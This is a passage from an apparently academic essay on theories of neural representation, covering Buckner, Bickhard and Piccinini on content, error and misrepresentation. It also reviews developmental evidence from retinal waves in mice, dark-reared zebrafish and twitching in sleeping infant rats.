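Over time, the groups tend to settle on features that reliably occur together in the animal's surroundings. Cats are a stable group because many features go with being a cat. The group *cat or tiger* is less stable because someone who uses it will make more wrong predictions.

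In this theory, an error is a failure to match a content that depends on later learning. Buckner argues that this does not require the future to cause the present, because the network calculates its errors only from its present predictions and present input. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience, it expects quacking and feathers. When it hears no quack, its brain produces an error signal, even though nothing in the brain specifies where its learning will end.

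This reply assumes that the animal can already represent quacking and feathers. Buckner says it can, because selection or simple conditioning has given it states with these more basic contents. So his theory explains how richer contents develop from simpler ones, but not how content first arises. A frog that cannot learn from its errors has only the simpler contents.

It also makes content depend on surroundings a creature may not have encountered yet. If the girl were about to move somewhere with many tigers and no cats, her state might be more likely to develop into a representation of tigers. Buckner accepts this, and adds that a state halfway between the two might split. A more serious worry is that if "properly functioning" is defined by evolutionary history, the theory still makes content depend on the past. Bickhard's account of function would avoid this, but Buckner would then have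 to defend that account too.

Buckner cites an experiment with ravens as evidence that the theory is useful. Ravens hide food, and they guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. Sceptics had argued that they respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze and have no idea of *seeing*. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first taught ravens to look through a peephole to see where an experimenter was hiding food. Later, the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as if a visible raven were watching, although there was no gaze to respond to. If their mental state had represented only the direction of gaze, this new cue should not have affected it. Buckner concludes that it represented seeing all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

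### What a failure reveals

A frog's tongue-flick can fail because the target was a pellet, the fly moved or the tongue was injured. Bickhard grants that failure shows only that at least one of the action's presuppositions was false. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that an action can also fail when the agent represented everything correctly, because it chose poor means or because something unforeseeable interfered.

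Bickhard can tolerate this because he assigns contents that specify so little. If the frog's state means only that flicking its tongue will now lead to eating, a failed flick shows that this was false, whatever caused the failure. He regards this lack of detail as a strength of his theory. But a person who mistakes a horse for a cow is wrong about something more specific, and one failed action will not reveal what it was.

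For Buckner, an error signal can be more informative, because the animal predicts many features at once and some may be present while others are missing. The decoy floats like a duck but doesn't quack. But a silent real duck would produce the same error. Suppose that half of the duck-like things on a pond are decoys, and that nine out of ten real ducks quack within a minute. A minute's silence then raises the probability of a decoy from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. Reasoning like this requires already having the idea of a decoy, which the animal in Buckner's example may not have.

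Buckner replies that the animal doesn't need to know what went wrong. It can try a revision, such as giving more weight to quacking, and if this was the wrong change, further errors will tend to undo it. This seems right about how an animal could improve, but it means that the content depends on the pattern of many errors and on the animal's surroundings, not on any single error.

A system can also locate an error by comparing several sources of information. Krystyna Bielecka's *I err therefore I think* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2019) extends Bickhard's theory with a model in which a system recognises its errors by a lack of coherence. If a thing looks like a block but feels flat, for example, the system can detect that something is wrong before any action has failed.

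*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that the error-detection requirement is too strong, because it would exclude representations that scientists posit to explain visual illusions. For instance, two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends can look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The visual system appears to represent them as unequal and does not correct itself. A defender of the requirement could say that the person detects the error with a ruler, even if the visual system doesn't. This reply works if content belongs to the whole person, as Buckner assumes for the contents he discusses, but not if the visual system has representations of its own.

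### Things beyond the reach of action

People think about numbers, distant stars and the causes of climate change, and it isn't obvious how action could give these thoughts their content. Bickhard starts with an easier case, a child's toy block. The child can turn it, chew it or drop it, and each action makes others possible. Turning the block over, for example, lets the child see the back. This network of possibilities survives when the child puts the block in a box, but not if someone burns it. Bickhard proposes that to represent the block is to anticipate this whole stable network, most of which the child will never try.

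For numbers, Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before giving up. The system's own activity comes in threes, even if nothing in its surroundings does. A second system that interacted with the first, as the first does with the world, could detect this and so represent *three*. Bickhard offers this as a sketch, to show that abstract ideas don't immediately refute his theory. It doesn't obviously extend to stars or dinosaurs, which are not features of anyone's own processing.

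Buzsáki describes thoughts and plans as deferred actions, and thinks that the brain uses the same mechanisms to imagine a walk to the supermarket as to take one. This account covers absent things that we could act on. Buckner's theory can cover more because it requires prediction rather than action, and an astronomer can predict an eclipse without being able to affect it. He also suggests that language and shared theories could support a further kind of content. But he does not assign a creature any content beyond what it could learn to discriminate given good evidence of its errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski, who use climate change as their example, limit their argument to cases where the agent can act on what it represents.

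In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski objects that theories like Bickhard's also count too many things as representations. He agrees that representations guide action but denies that guiding action makes them representations. Similarly, enabling people to travel long distances doesn't make something a car, because other machines do that too. He thinks a representation must also correspond to what it represents.

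Bickhard argues against relying on correspondence. A toy car that steers by following a groove in a card can get through a maze if the groove has the same shape as the maze. But if the car responded to magnetism along the groove instead, the same card would steer it along a different path. So whether the card matches the maze depends on how the car uses it. This is a good reason not to treat correspondence as sufficient by itself, but it doesn't refute Gładziejewski's combined view, because the way a system uses a vehicle can determine which of the vehicle's features have to match the world.

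## Piccinini's proposal: content and processing learned together

Bickhard, Buzsáki and Buckner mainly try to explain what gives a state its content. Piccinini uses the same ideas of action, prediction and error, but also asks how the processing of a state comes to suit its content. He proposes that a single learning process shapes both, so nothing has to match them afterwards. He argues that this learning depends on a body, surroundings, continuous action and internal signals of value, and that a theory that includes all four can solve the six problems of content together.

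### A simulation that guides the animal

For Piccinini, a neural representation is one state of a *simulation*, which is a system of internal states that partly mirrors a target and can change as the target changes. The nervous system has the functions of building a simulation of the body and its surroundings, using it to command the muscles, and updating it with sensory signals and copies of those commands.

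Suppose a cat sees a mouse run behind a sofa. While the mouse is in view, light from it keeps the brain's simulation up to date. When the mouse disappears, the simulation keeps running, and the cat goes to wait at the other end of the sofa. The brain has to account for the cat's own movement, because the sofa will look different from the new position even though it hasn't moved. If no mouse comes out, the brain can revise the simulation. This system has all four features of a structural representation.

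The content of such a state is hard to put into words. Piccinini suggests something like "cat on mat there now", plus a prediction of what will happen next. He avoids saying "*that* the cat is on the mat" because the state is not a sentence and is more detailed than one.

Piccinini thinks that one account can explain both what makes a state work as a representation and what gives it its content, whereas the philosopher William Ramsey has argued that we need two. Piccinini accepts a version of teleosemantics on which a state's content is the information it has the function of carrying. If a brain has the function of keeping a simulation accurate, the states of the simulation have the function of carrying information about their targets, so they already have content.

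Unlike Millikan and Neander, Piccinini does not base functions on past selection, and he says this allows content to cause behaviour.

### What active learning requires

Before a brain learns anything, genes and development have largely determined its main divisions, much of the wiring between them, and how sense organs turn stimuli into firing. But its connections can still change, and Piccinini thinks they do so through *active learning*, which is learning from real-time feedback on one's own actions, guided by internal signals of value. He takes the term from education, where it refers to methods such as discussion and role play rather than listening to lectures.

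The body provides fast feedback as well as sense organs and muscles. When an infant waves an arm, signals about the movement reach the brain almost immediately after the command. The surroundings, by contrast, mostly stay as they are while the infant moves, though they look different from each new position, and they change in particular ways when the infant acts on them. Piccinini argues that a brain can use these differences to learn which signals come from its body and which come from the world.

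Action continually produces this feedback. Each command changes the body's position and what the senses receive, and some commands also change the surroundings. The brain predicts these changes, compares its predictions with the actual sensory input, and adjusts its connections.

Finally, affect supplies signals of value. Prediction errors alone could improve a cat's simulation of a dog, but they wouldn't make fleeing a better response than stalking. The brain also needs a signal that one outcome is worse than another. Piccinini stresses that these signals are internal and of several kinds. A parent's "yes" or "no" can teach a child only after the child has learned what these words mean.

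But signals of value must suit the animal's needs. If injury caused pleasure, a cat would learn to seek out injury, and learning couldn't easily correct this because it relies on the same signals. Natural selection presumably made injury painful. So active learning leaves part of the coordination problem to evolution, though perhaps a small part, since a few such signals can train many connections.

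Piccinini also uses this account to explain where original content comes from. It comes from evolution, which shapes development, and from active learning, neither of which requires an interpreter.

### Learning the state and its use

A computer needs a programmer to give its data meaning, because the program's operations don't determine what the data mean. Piccinini argues that content and processing are not separate in this way in a network of neurons. Learning changes the connections that determine what a state responds to and, at the same time, those that determine what the state does.

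As a toy example of how this could work, suppose a kitten's brain contains two cells, P and Q. Both respond weakly to dogs and to mice, and both have weak connections to fleeing and to stalking. By chance, P responds slightly more to dogs and Q slightly more to mice. A dog approaches, P fires, and the kitten happens to back away. The danger passes, and a signal of relief strengthens every connection that was just active, including those from the eyes to P and the one from P to fleeing. After many such episodes with dogs and mice, P responds mainly to dogs and makes the kitten flee, while Q responds mainly to mice and makes it stalk. If P had started out responding slightly more to mice, the cells would have ended up with each other's roles, and the kitten would behave just as well.

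Real brains are far more complicated, and Piccinini does not commit to a particular learning rule. But the example shows why nothing in the kitten has to find out what P is about before connecting it to the right muscles. The signal of relief only has to reach the connections on both sides of P, and needs no access to dogs or to a list of what the cells mean.

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) uses this idea to argue against Fodor's view that the brain processes sentence-like symbols as a digital computer does. Conventional computers keep memory separate from processors and learn and compute at different times, whereas networks of neurons process information, store it and learn at the same time, through the same connections. Piccinini argues that these networks can therefore build their own representations while learning to process them, which explains something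 that Fodor's followers could not. He also rejects Fodor's view on other grounds, including evidence that neurons do not use a digital code.

Piccinini goes further and says that the common origin of contents and operations guarantees that they match. That seems too strong, because an animal's processing suits its contents only as well as its feedback allows. For example, a kitten frightened by a vacuum cleaner may learn to recognise vacuum cleaners and to flee from them in the same few minutes, although they will never hurt it. Further feedback could correct this response, but the kitten never gets it because it always runs away.

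### What the body adds

Piccinini accepts that states and operations also develop together in artificial neural networks that have no bodies, but he argues that joint learning is not enough for original content, which also requires a body, surroundings and action. He also says that being situated solves the coordination problem. These claims are compatible, because until a state has content there is nothing for its processing to match. Still, joint learning explains most of the coordination, and the body's main role is to help give the states content.

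How much a body contributes to this is less clear. A network could receive only film of a street and learn to predict the next frame. When the image of a dog grew, the network would have no copy of a motor command to help it work out whether the dog or the camera had moved closer. It also couldn't walk around the dog to see what happens, and nothing would depend on whether its predictions were right. These are good reasons to think a body makes it much easier to learn about objects. But they don't show that a network without one could never do so, because enough film might contain the regularities it needs.

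In a footnote, Piccinini allows that some forms of situatedness may play no part in cases of atypical development or brain disease. If someone can acquire ordinary representations without one of the four ingredients, that ingredient is not necessary, though it may be part of how most brains learn. Whether an ingredient is necessary is partly an empirical question. Piccinini (2024) says in *Embodied (4EA) Cognitive Computational Neuroscience* that researchers must test ideas about coordination by studying embodied nervous systems.

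### Content as a causal power

The firing in Cinnamon's brain moves her tongue, and it seems the firing would do so whatever it was about. Piccinini responds that the firing's content is one of its causal powers within the system it belongs to, rather than a property separate from what the firing can do.

He points out that many causal powers depend on relations. A neuron, for example, has the power to send a signal only if something is there to receive it. He also thinks that one property can be both the result of a power and a power itself. A truck's momentum results from the truck's power to set itself in motion, and is also a power to move whatever the truck hits. Similarly, the content of a state that represents dogs results from the brain's power to track dogs, and is also a power to guide behaviour towards them. Particular cells carry this content, but they could not carry it without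 their connections to the rest of the brain.

If this means only that a state guides behaviour because it has the power to guide behaviour, it explains very little. We learn nothing about opium from hearing that it makes people sleep because it has the power to do so. Appealing to the state's power to *track* dogs explains more, because a cat whose state tracks dogs well will usually flee at the right moments, while a cat whose state tracks them badly will often flee from nothing or fail to flee.

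*Neural Representations Unobserved*, an article in *Synthese*, sets out a similar argument from Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. If someone redraws a map to resemble the terrain less closely, its user will get lost more often. The resemblance helps determine what the map represents, so a change in content has changed what happens. This is a good argument, but it shows that content explains why actions succeed, not why a muscle contracts. That may be enough for psychology, since psychologists often want to know how a rat manages to reach its food and not only why its legs move.

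The article then argues against the whole approach, claiming that no one has observed a structural representation in the brain, whether in single neurons, neural maps or patterns across many cells. Its test requires each relevant part of the neural model to correspond to just one part of the target, so a map that used one dot for both Paris and Rome would fail. Piccinini could reply that he requires only a homomorphism, which in mathematics can map several things onto one. Such a model would blur some distinctions, but he doesn't expect neural content to be perfectly precise.

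Tracking and guiding can also conflict. In Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes, certain cells in the tectum responded to things below the frog but made it strike upwards. These cells represented *below* if content is the power to track, but *above* if it is the power to guide. Piccinini defines content by both powers and does not discuss cases where they conflict. In an animal that learns from its misses, the conflict should be temporary, because feedback will change one power or the other until they agree again. His account therefore suits people wearing prisms, who learn from their misses, much better than it suits Sperry's frogs, which did not.

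### A duplicate with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an atom-for-atom duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On theories that base content on history, its states have no content, just as the heart of Bickhard's imaginary lion has no function.

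Some philosophers are untroubled by this result. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* reports that many think Millikan dealt with such cases in 1984, although journals still publish articles about Swampman. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarises a reply by David Papineau, who compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H2O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves exactly like water, but this doesn't cast doubt on the discovery.

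In his reply, Papineau defends theories on which Swampman's states have no content. It is not clear whether Piccinini's theory is one of them, because he does not discuss the case. If content is a present causal power, then Swampman's states have it immediately, because they would track dogs and guide its behaviour as well as Davidson's did. But Piccinini also says that neural representations require interaction with the body and environment to exist. In his 2025 article, he adds that their content depends on how the nervous system constructs them, and Swampman's nervous system did not construct its states.

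He does discuss a different pair of duplicates, two exactly similar animals that live in different places and have each learned to respond to a local substance. The substances differ chemically, but neither animal could ever tell them apart. Hilary Putnam's view of content implies that the animals' states represent different substances. Piccinini holds instead that both animals represent something that can be either substance. He compares this to the word "jade", which applied to two minerals long before chemists discovered that there were two. Unlike Swampman, these animals have histories. But the contents Piccinini assigns depend on what the animals can distinguish, and Swampman can distinguish everything that Davidson could.

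Piccinini's most consistent position is therefore probably that Swampman's states have content. Past learning would then explain how real animals acquire content, but it would not be part of what content *is*. A body and surroundings would still matter in the present, since nothing can track dogs without sense organs. His solution to the coordination problem would also still work, because active learning explains why processing suits content in other creatures, even though in Swampman the match is an enormous coincidence.

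If Piccinini denied that Swampman's states have content, he would face a harder problem. Davidson and Swampman would differ in content but not in anything they could do, so it would be hard to maintain that content is a causal power.

Lalor (1998) argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that content must depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives them functions. This is a historical condition, but he thinks Swampman's states can come to meet it. Piccinini could say something similar, because he defines functions as *stable* contributions to an organism's goals, and a creature that has existed for one second has had little time to make any.

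Removing history from a theory of content also creates difficulties for ordinary animals. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that such theories define content by what a system is disposed to do, so they must specify the relevant conditions. If these include the animal's actual condition, content is too easy to lose. Someone whose optic nerves have been cut can no longer correct visual states by looking, but can still have visual images, which have content. The alternative is to use standard conditions, as we do when we call a sugar cube wrapped in cling film soluble because it would dissolve if unwrapped. For a brain, however, standard conditions seem to be those in which everything works as designed, and Hundertmark argues that biological design depends on past selection.

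Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution comes from Piccinini's earlier work, which bases functions on types of trait, an idea Piccinini uses again in 2022. A damaged visual system still has the function of tracking objects because other systems of its type can track them. This solves the problem of the cut nerves, but it raises the question of what makes two visual systems members of one type. Common descent would make functions depend on history again and exclude Swampman, while similarity would require someone to say how similar the systems must be.

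Hundertmark also doubts that content can be a cause under theories of this kind. He does not explain why, but an obvious reason is that if an animal's damaged state has its content only because of what similar states do in other animals, it is hard to see how that content could affect what the animal itself does.

### Why the state represents the flower

Piccinini thinks that neural content needs to be only as precise as the animal's behaviour requires, so he does not try to choose a single English word for the content of the frog's signal. He thinks neuroscientists should discover that content by finding what cells respond to most strongly in fairly good sensory conditions. If "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" pick out the same objects where frogs live, it doesn't matter which we use. In a footnote, he concedes that the usual labels may not pick out the same objects, since frogs eat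 much more than flies.

This is a reasonable attitude to labels, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander. Their theories give different accounts of a toad that hunts a strip of cardboard, and Piccinini's advice is to study what the toad's cells respond to, which comes close to siding with Neander.

His solution to the problem of distality is more original. When an animal sees a flower, its brain state correlates with every link in the causal chain from the flower to the brain, but Piccinini points out that the links behave differently when the animal moves. The flower stays where it is while its image slides across the retina, grows, shrinks and disappears with each blink. A brain that predicts what it will see next has to find what remains constant through these changes.

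A flower 5 centimetres wide, seen from a metre away, takes up about 2.9 degrees of the visual field, the same as a flower 10 centimetres wide at two metres. If the viewer steps half a metre closer, the image of the smaller flower doubles in size, while that of the larger one grows by only a third. A brain that registered only the size of the image could not predict which would happen. It could do so if it represented the flower's width and distance and received a copy of the command to step forward.

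One could object that the brain is still only predicting activity in the retina, so the state might represent a complicated proximal pattern made up of all the images a flower could produce as the viewer moves. This pattern would be as constant as the flower. Piccinini could answer that these images have nothing in common except that a flower would cause them, and that the animal directs its actions at the flower. A bee, for example, lands on the flower and not on the light in its eye. This seems a good reason to prefer the distal content, though it relies on the animal's actions as well as on prediction.

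### A horse in the dark

Someone sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. Teleosemantics traditionally explains such a mistake as a failure of function. The person's state has the function of responding to cows, but here it has responded to a horse. Piccinini thinks this is nearly right, but that nobody has explained precisely enough what fixes the function. He rejects evolutionary history as the basis, and he rejects Dretske's learning period because brains never stop learning.

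Piccinini suggests comparing the predictions of the representations available to the person. The COW representation predicts that the animal will look more like a cow up close, that it will moo, and that it will leave cow footprints. The HORSE representation makes different predictions. He says that a system misrepresents something when it activates one representation but has another that makes better predictions about that thing. As more evidence arrives, a system that is working properly will switch to the better one.

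The comparison covers what the animal *would* do and how it *would* look in various conditions. So the person is wrong before the horse neighs, and remains wrong even if they walk away without finding out. This is an advantage over theories that require that an organism can detect its own errors. The account also gives a plausible result for Sperry's frogs. When a fly was below the frog, the frog's brain activated a state that normally goes with flies above it. Another state in the same map would have guided the tongue to the fly, so we can count the active state as an error even though the frog never switched to the other one.

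But suppose the person has never seen or heard of a horse. The COW representation may then lead to better predictions than any other the person has, since horses and cows are similar in size and shape and both eat grass. If so, the person hasn't misrepresented the horse by Piccinini's definition. The same problem arises with Buckner's daughter, who called a tiger a big kitty. If she had no better category for it, she made no mistake by this definition. Piccinini does not consider such cases.

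He could extend the definition in either of two ways. He could count representations that the animal would probably acquire with further learning, as Buckner does, but then content or error would depend on the future. Or he could drop the comparison and judge a representation by how accurate its own predictions are, which fits his view that accuracy comes in degrees. The person who has never heard of horses expects a moo and would get a neigh, so the representation is inaccurate to that extent. The second change seems simpler, but he would then have to decide how much inaccuracy counts as a mistake, because even a good representation of a cow makes some wrong predictions.

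### Representations that exist before learning

Some animals seem to have representations they did not learn, such as the frog's prey signal. Piccinini allows that a brain may begin with innate representations or may be closer to a blank slate. If it does begin with them, he says, evolution and development must have built them by processes "sufficiently analogous to active learning", because otherwise their contents would not match the operations on them and they could not work as representations.

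This shows that innate representations must be coordinated to work, but it doesn't explain how they arise. Brook and Stainton made the same complaint about Fodor. Piccinini doesn't say how close the analogy must be, and it is weak in some respects. Natural selection provides no feedback while an animal is acting, receives no copies of the animal's commands, and has no signals of value.

Selection does resemble the kitten's learning in one important way, because it can shape both what a state responds to and what it causes, as the signal of relief does in the kitten. A mutation can change either one, and the animal's survival depends on how well the two work together. If that is enough to coordinate the frog's signal with its tongue, then coordination requires some process that changes both and keeps the combinations that work, but that process need not involve real-time feedback or prediction.

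Piccinini could accept this broader principle and treat active learning as its most flexible form. But the principle still leaves a gap between selection and learning. A mammal's genes do not specify each connection in its brain, and many connections form before the animal has opened its eyes or done anything that could succeed or fail.

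## Development before experience: retinal waves, infant twitches and rewired ferrets

A mouse opens its eyes about two weeks after birth. By then its optic nerves form an orderly map in its brain, and some cells in its retinas respond to movement in one direction and not in others. Feedback from seeing cannot have produced this order. Some of it comes from molecules that guide growing nerve fibres, and some from activity that the nervous system generates by itself.

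### How waves sharpen a map

Chemical signals lay out the first map from the eye to the tectum. Sperry concluded from his frog experiments that each fibre from the eye carries a chemical tag matching one at its destination. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* (Kutsarova, Munz and Ruthazer, 2017) describes molecules that work roughly like this. Fibres from the side of the retina nearest the temple carry a lot of a receptor called EphA. Cells at the back of the tectum carry a lot of ephrin-A, which binds to the receptor and repels the fibre, so these fibres settle at the front. But such gradients in receptor and ephrin levels give only a coarse map.

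In mammals, retinal waves then make the map more precise. A few cells in the retina start firing without any light, and the firing spreads slowly across their neighbours. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* dates the first waves in mice to a few days before birth. For most of the first ten days after birth, a wave occurs about once a minute.

Suppose T, a cell in the mouse's superior colliculus (the mammalian counterpart of the frog's tectum), has weak connections from three retinal cells. A and B are neighbours, and Z is some distance away. When a wave crosses A and B, they fire almost together and make T fire, which strengthens both connections. Z fires at a different time, and Z alone cannot make T fire, so its connection weakens. Each retinal cell fires in a burst every minute or two, roughly a thousand times a day, so small changes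 add up. Eventually T receives signals from only one small patch of retina. The coarse map gave the cells around T similar inputs at the start, so they end up receiving signals from patches next to T's.

This process can detect only which retinal cells are close together. An upside-down map would keep the same neighbours and fit the waves just as well, but a mouse using it would look down for things above it. The chemical gradients must therefore determine which way up the map goes.

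### Disrupting the waves

Researchers have long debated whether the pattern of retinal waves matters or only the amount of activity. Arroyo and Feller (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry*, call waves *instructive* if their pattern carries information about the map, and *permissive* if development needs only enough firing for some other process to operate. This is hard to test because most ways of changing the pattern also change the amount of activity.

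Many of the experiments use mice that lack the β2 subunit, part of the receptor that the early waves depend on. Instead of normal waves, these mice have rare, large and fast flashes of activity, often in both eyes at once. Their maps are blurred, and fibres from the two eyes fail to separate into their own territories. When researchers used a drug to make the flashes more frequent, the two eyes' fibres separated better, but the maps stayed blurred. So a sharp map seems to require local waves, not just more firing.

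Another group of mice lacked the subunit only at the two sides of the retina. Waves still crossed a central strip, and fibres from this strip formed a normal map while fibres from the sides spread diffusely. In a third experiment, researchers made retinal cells light-sensitive and used light to control their firing. Making both eyes fire together impaired the separation of their fibres, but making them fire at different times did not. Arroyo and Feller conclude that in mice the waves' pattern is instructive. The evidence from ferrets is less clear, because when one research team disrupted the waves with a toxin, the fibres from the two eyes still separated.

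The waves may also prepare the brain to detect motion. When a mouse walks forward, the image of its surroundings slides across each retina towards the nose. Ge and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that from about the eighth to the eleventh day after birth, before the mouse can see, waves tend to travel in the same direction. When they disrupted this tendency, cells in the superior colliculus became less selective for the direction of motion. David Berson, a vision researcher who was not involved in the study, told Williams that evolution seems to have built a visual system that can simulate what it will see later (*Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*).

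Computer models suggest that retinal waves contain enough structure for this. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) simulated waves and applied a learning rule that extracts slowly changing features. The rule produced units resembling complex cells, cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a certain tilt anywhere within a small region. *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus* (Teh, Sibille and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which the direction of the waves lines up the colliculus's map of edge tilts with the visual flow produced by moving forward.

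### Direction without sight

The retina's direction-selective cells fall into four groups, which prefer motion towards the nose, towards the temple, up or down. The directions they prefer vary across the retina to match the flow that the animal's own movement produces. To test whether mice learn this match by moving around with their eyes open, Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, raised mice in complete darkness. They removed the retinas, showed them moving patterns and recorded the cells' responses with a fluorescent dye. The maps of preferred directions in adult mice reared in the dark were indistinguishable from those of normal adults, and the maps were already largely in place at eye opening.

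Early spontaneous activity mattered much more. In mice without the β2 subunit, which have about 80 per cent fewer waves in the first week, hardly any cells were selective for horizontal motion, but many were still selective for vertical motion. The cells that should have preferred motion towards the nose were present in normal numbers but responded equally to every direction. The missing receptor also helps a mature retina detect direction, so Tiriac and colleagues blocked it with a drug in normal retinas. This weakened selectivity for all directions about equally, so the horizontal loss must have arisen during development.

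The direction of the waves does not seem to explain this loss, because Tiriac and colleagues found that the waves in these mice still travelled towards the nose in the second week. The relevant retinal cells also had a normal shape. The researchers call the mechanism a mystery, and allow that the cause might be the long-term lack of the receptor rather than the lack of waves. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* reports that another kind of selectivity, for the orientation of lines, develops in the retina without normal waves or visual experience.

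### A brain that starts up already tuned

The strongest evidence for an inherited programme comes from zebrafish. When stripes drift past a young zebrafish, it turns and swims with them, which in nature keeps it from being swept downstream. For *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024), Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert first raised fish in darkness and tested them at six days old. In their first trial, the fish made a median of 94 per cent of their turns in the direction the stripes were moving.

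The experimenters then kept other fish in an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical impulses neurons use to signal, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the test on day six. This prevented spontaneous activity as well as vision. Just after the fish were removed from the drug, 55 per cent of their turns were correct, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day, compared with 96 per cent in normal fish.

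The drug slowly wearing off explains the fish's delayed improvement better than rapid learning does. The experimenters recorded from the fish's brains during this period. If the fish had been learning, cells would have responded to motion in any direction at first and become selective later. Instead, the cells were selective for direction as soon as they responded at all.

The fish swam less than half as often as other fish, and some had hunched backs. The drug left other kinds of signalling between cells intact. But the experiment shows that a vertebrate can develop a working link between what it sees and what it does without any nerve impulses to shape it.

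This seems to conflict with the mouse experiments. Barabási and colleagues suggest that silencing only some cells gives the others an advantage in the competition for connections, so the damage doesn't show that activity is normally needed. This could explain the results in mice with waves only in the centre of the retina. It is less convincing for mice that lack the subunit everywhere, although their flashes are abnormal activity rather than silence, and abnormal activity may do more harm than none. Mice may also depend on activity more than zebrafish do. No one has silenced a mouse's whole brain throughout development and then let activity resume.

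### What a map is about before it is used

Before a newborn mouse opens its eyes, a wave of activity in the retina can produce a matching wave in the superior colliculus, much as a moving scene will later. The wave's function at this age is to shape neural connections, and nothing suggests that the mouse acts on it as if the world were moving, so it would be odd to say that the mouse is hallucinating a moving scene.

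On Millikan's theory, the wave could have a different content. If the consumer of the signal is the process that strengthens connections, that process works properly when cells that fire together are neighbours. The joint firing would then represent *these cells are close together*, and the experimenters who made both eyes fire at once would have caused a misrepresentation. This stretches the idea of representation a long way, but it specifies what the signal tracks and what would count as an error.

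The map is a better candidate for content about the world. It has one of Piccinini's four features of a structural representation, since its layout partly mirrors the layout of what the eye will see. But before the eyes open, it receives no signals from the surroundings and guides no behaviour towards them. Piccinini could say that it already has the function of doing these things, just as a smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke before anyone fits the battery. Even so, no state of the map yet represents anything in particular.

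A zebrafish raised in the dark turns the right way the first time it sees moving stripes. If a visual state had content only after feedback from earlier seeing, this first turn would not depend on any visual content, but an identical turn a day later might. It is more plausible that the fish's visual state represents the direction of motion from the start, as theories that base content on natural selection imply.

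The waves change connections in the same kind of way as learning, but the mouse gets no feedback on whether its map works. The waves suit its later life presumably because ancestors whose waves prepared them for walking forwards did better. This makes the waves part of an inherited programme that uses a learning mechanism. Piccinini's analogy with active learning is weak here, because the waves involve no action, no signal of value and no correction of errors.

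### Twitches in sleeping rats

Infant rats get feedback from movement while they sleep. During active sleep, the infant form of REM sleep, their muscles are slack except for small jerks of the limbs, called twitches. Dooley and Blumberg's *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* (2018) reports about 300 forelimb twitches on average and only 60 waking movements in half-hour recordings of eight-day-old rats.

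Mark Blumberg's group at the University of Iowa thinks twitches help the brain learn about the body. When a rat is awake and struggling, many muscles move at once, so it is hard to tell which command produced which sensation. A twitch is brief and occurs while the other muscles are inactive. The brain sends one command, a limb jerks, and a signal comes back from that limb.

Infant twitches can aid development only if the brain receives the sensory signals they produce. In *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements*, Tiriac and Blumberg (2016) recorded from a brainstem relay that receives signals from the forelimb muscles, in rats eight to ten days old. The relay responded strongly 10 to 50 milliseconds after a twitch, but much less to waking movements. When an experimenter stimulated the limb, the relay responded about equally in sleep and waking,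 so it had not shut down in waking. When Tiriac and Blumberg blocked inhibition in the relay with drugs, it responded more to waking movements, while its response to twitches stayed the same.

They conclude that when the rat is awake, a copy of the motor command cancels the expected feedback, which leaves the rat more sensitive to things it did not cause. This cancellation does not happen during a twitch, so the brain processes the feedback as if it were unexpected. If the developing brain cancelled this feedback too, it would lose a major source of information about its own limbs.

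The missing cancellation left it unclear whether the brain sends out a copy of the command during a twitch at all. Mukherjee, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2018), in *Corollary discharge in precerebellar nuclei of sleeping infant rats*, looked for a copy in two structures that send signals to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Cells that command a twitch fire 20 to 40 milliseconds before it, and cells that receive feedback fire at least 10 milliseconds after it starts. In one of the structures, the inferior olive, 23 of 37 cells fired within 10 milliseconds of the start of the twitch. That is too late for the command and too early for most feedback, and the olive does not produce movement. These cells were therefore probably carrying a copy. In the other structure, some cells carried copies and others carried feedback. The cerebellum thus receives both signals it would need to learn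 what a command does.

Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025), in *A transient feature of the inferior olive*, tested whether this learning depends on the olive. In 12-day-old rats, the olive responds well to twitches but only weakly when an experimenter moves the limb. By 20 days, it responds strongly to both. Around this age, cells in the motor thalamus, which receives the cerebellum's output, begin to fire in step with the twitching limb. Signals from the limb would arrive too late to produce this timing, so the researchers interpret it as a sign that the cerebellum has a forward model of the movement.

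The researchers used drugs to destroy the fibres from the olive to the cerebellum in some rats at 12 days and in others at 19 days, with eight rats in each group. At 20 days, timing in the thalamus was normal in the undamaged rats and the rats with the later damage. In the rats with the earlier damage, the thalamus responded much later than normal. So the forward model needs these fibres to develop, but once it exists it can work without them for at least a day.

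This is good evidence about the fibres but less direct evidence about twitches. The damage removed everything the fibres carry, including any signals from waking movements, and the rats went on twitching. An experiment that stopped only the twitches would be a better test, though hard to do without disturbing sleep.

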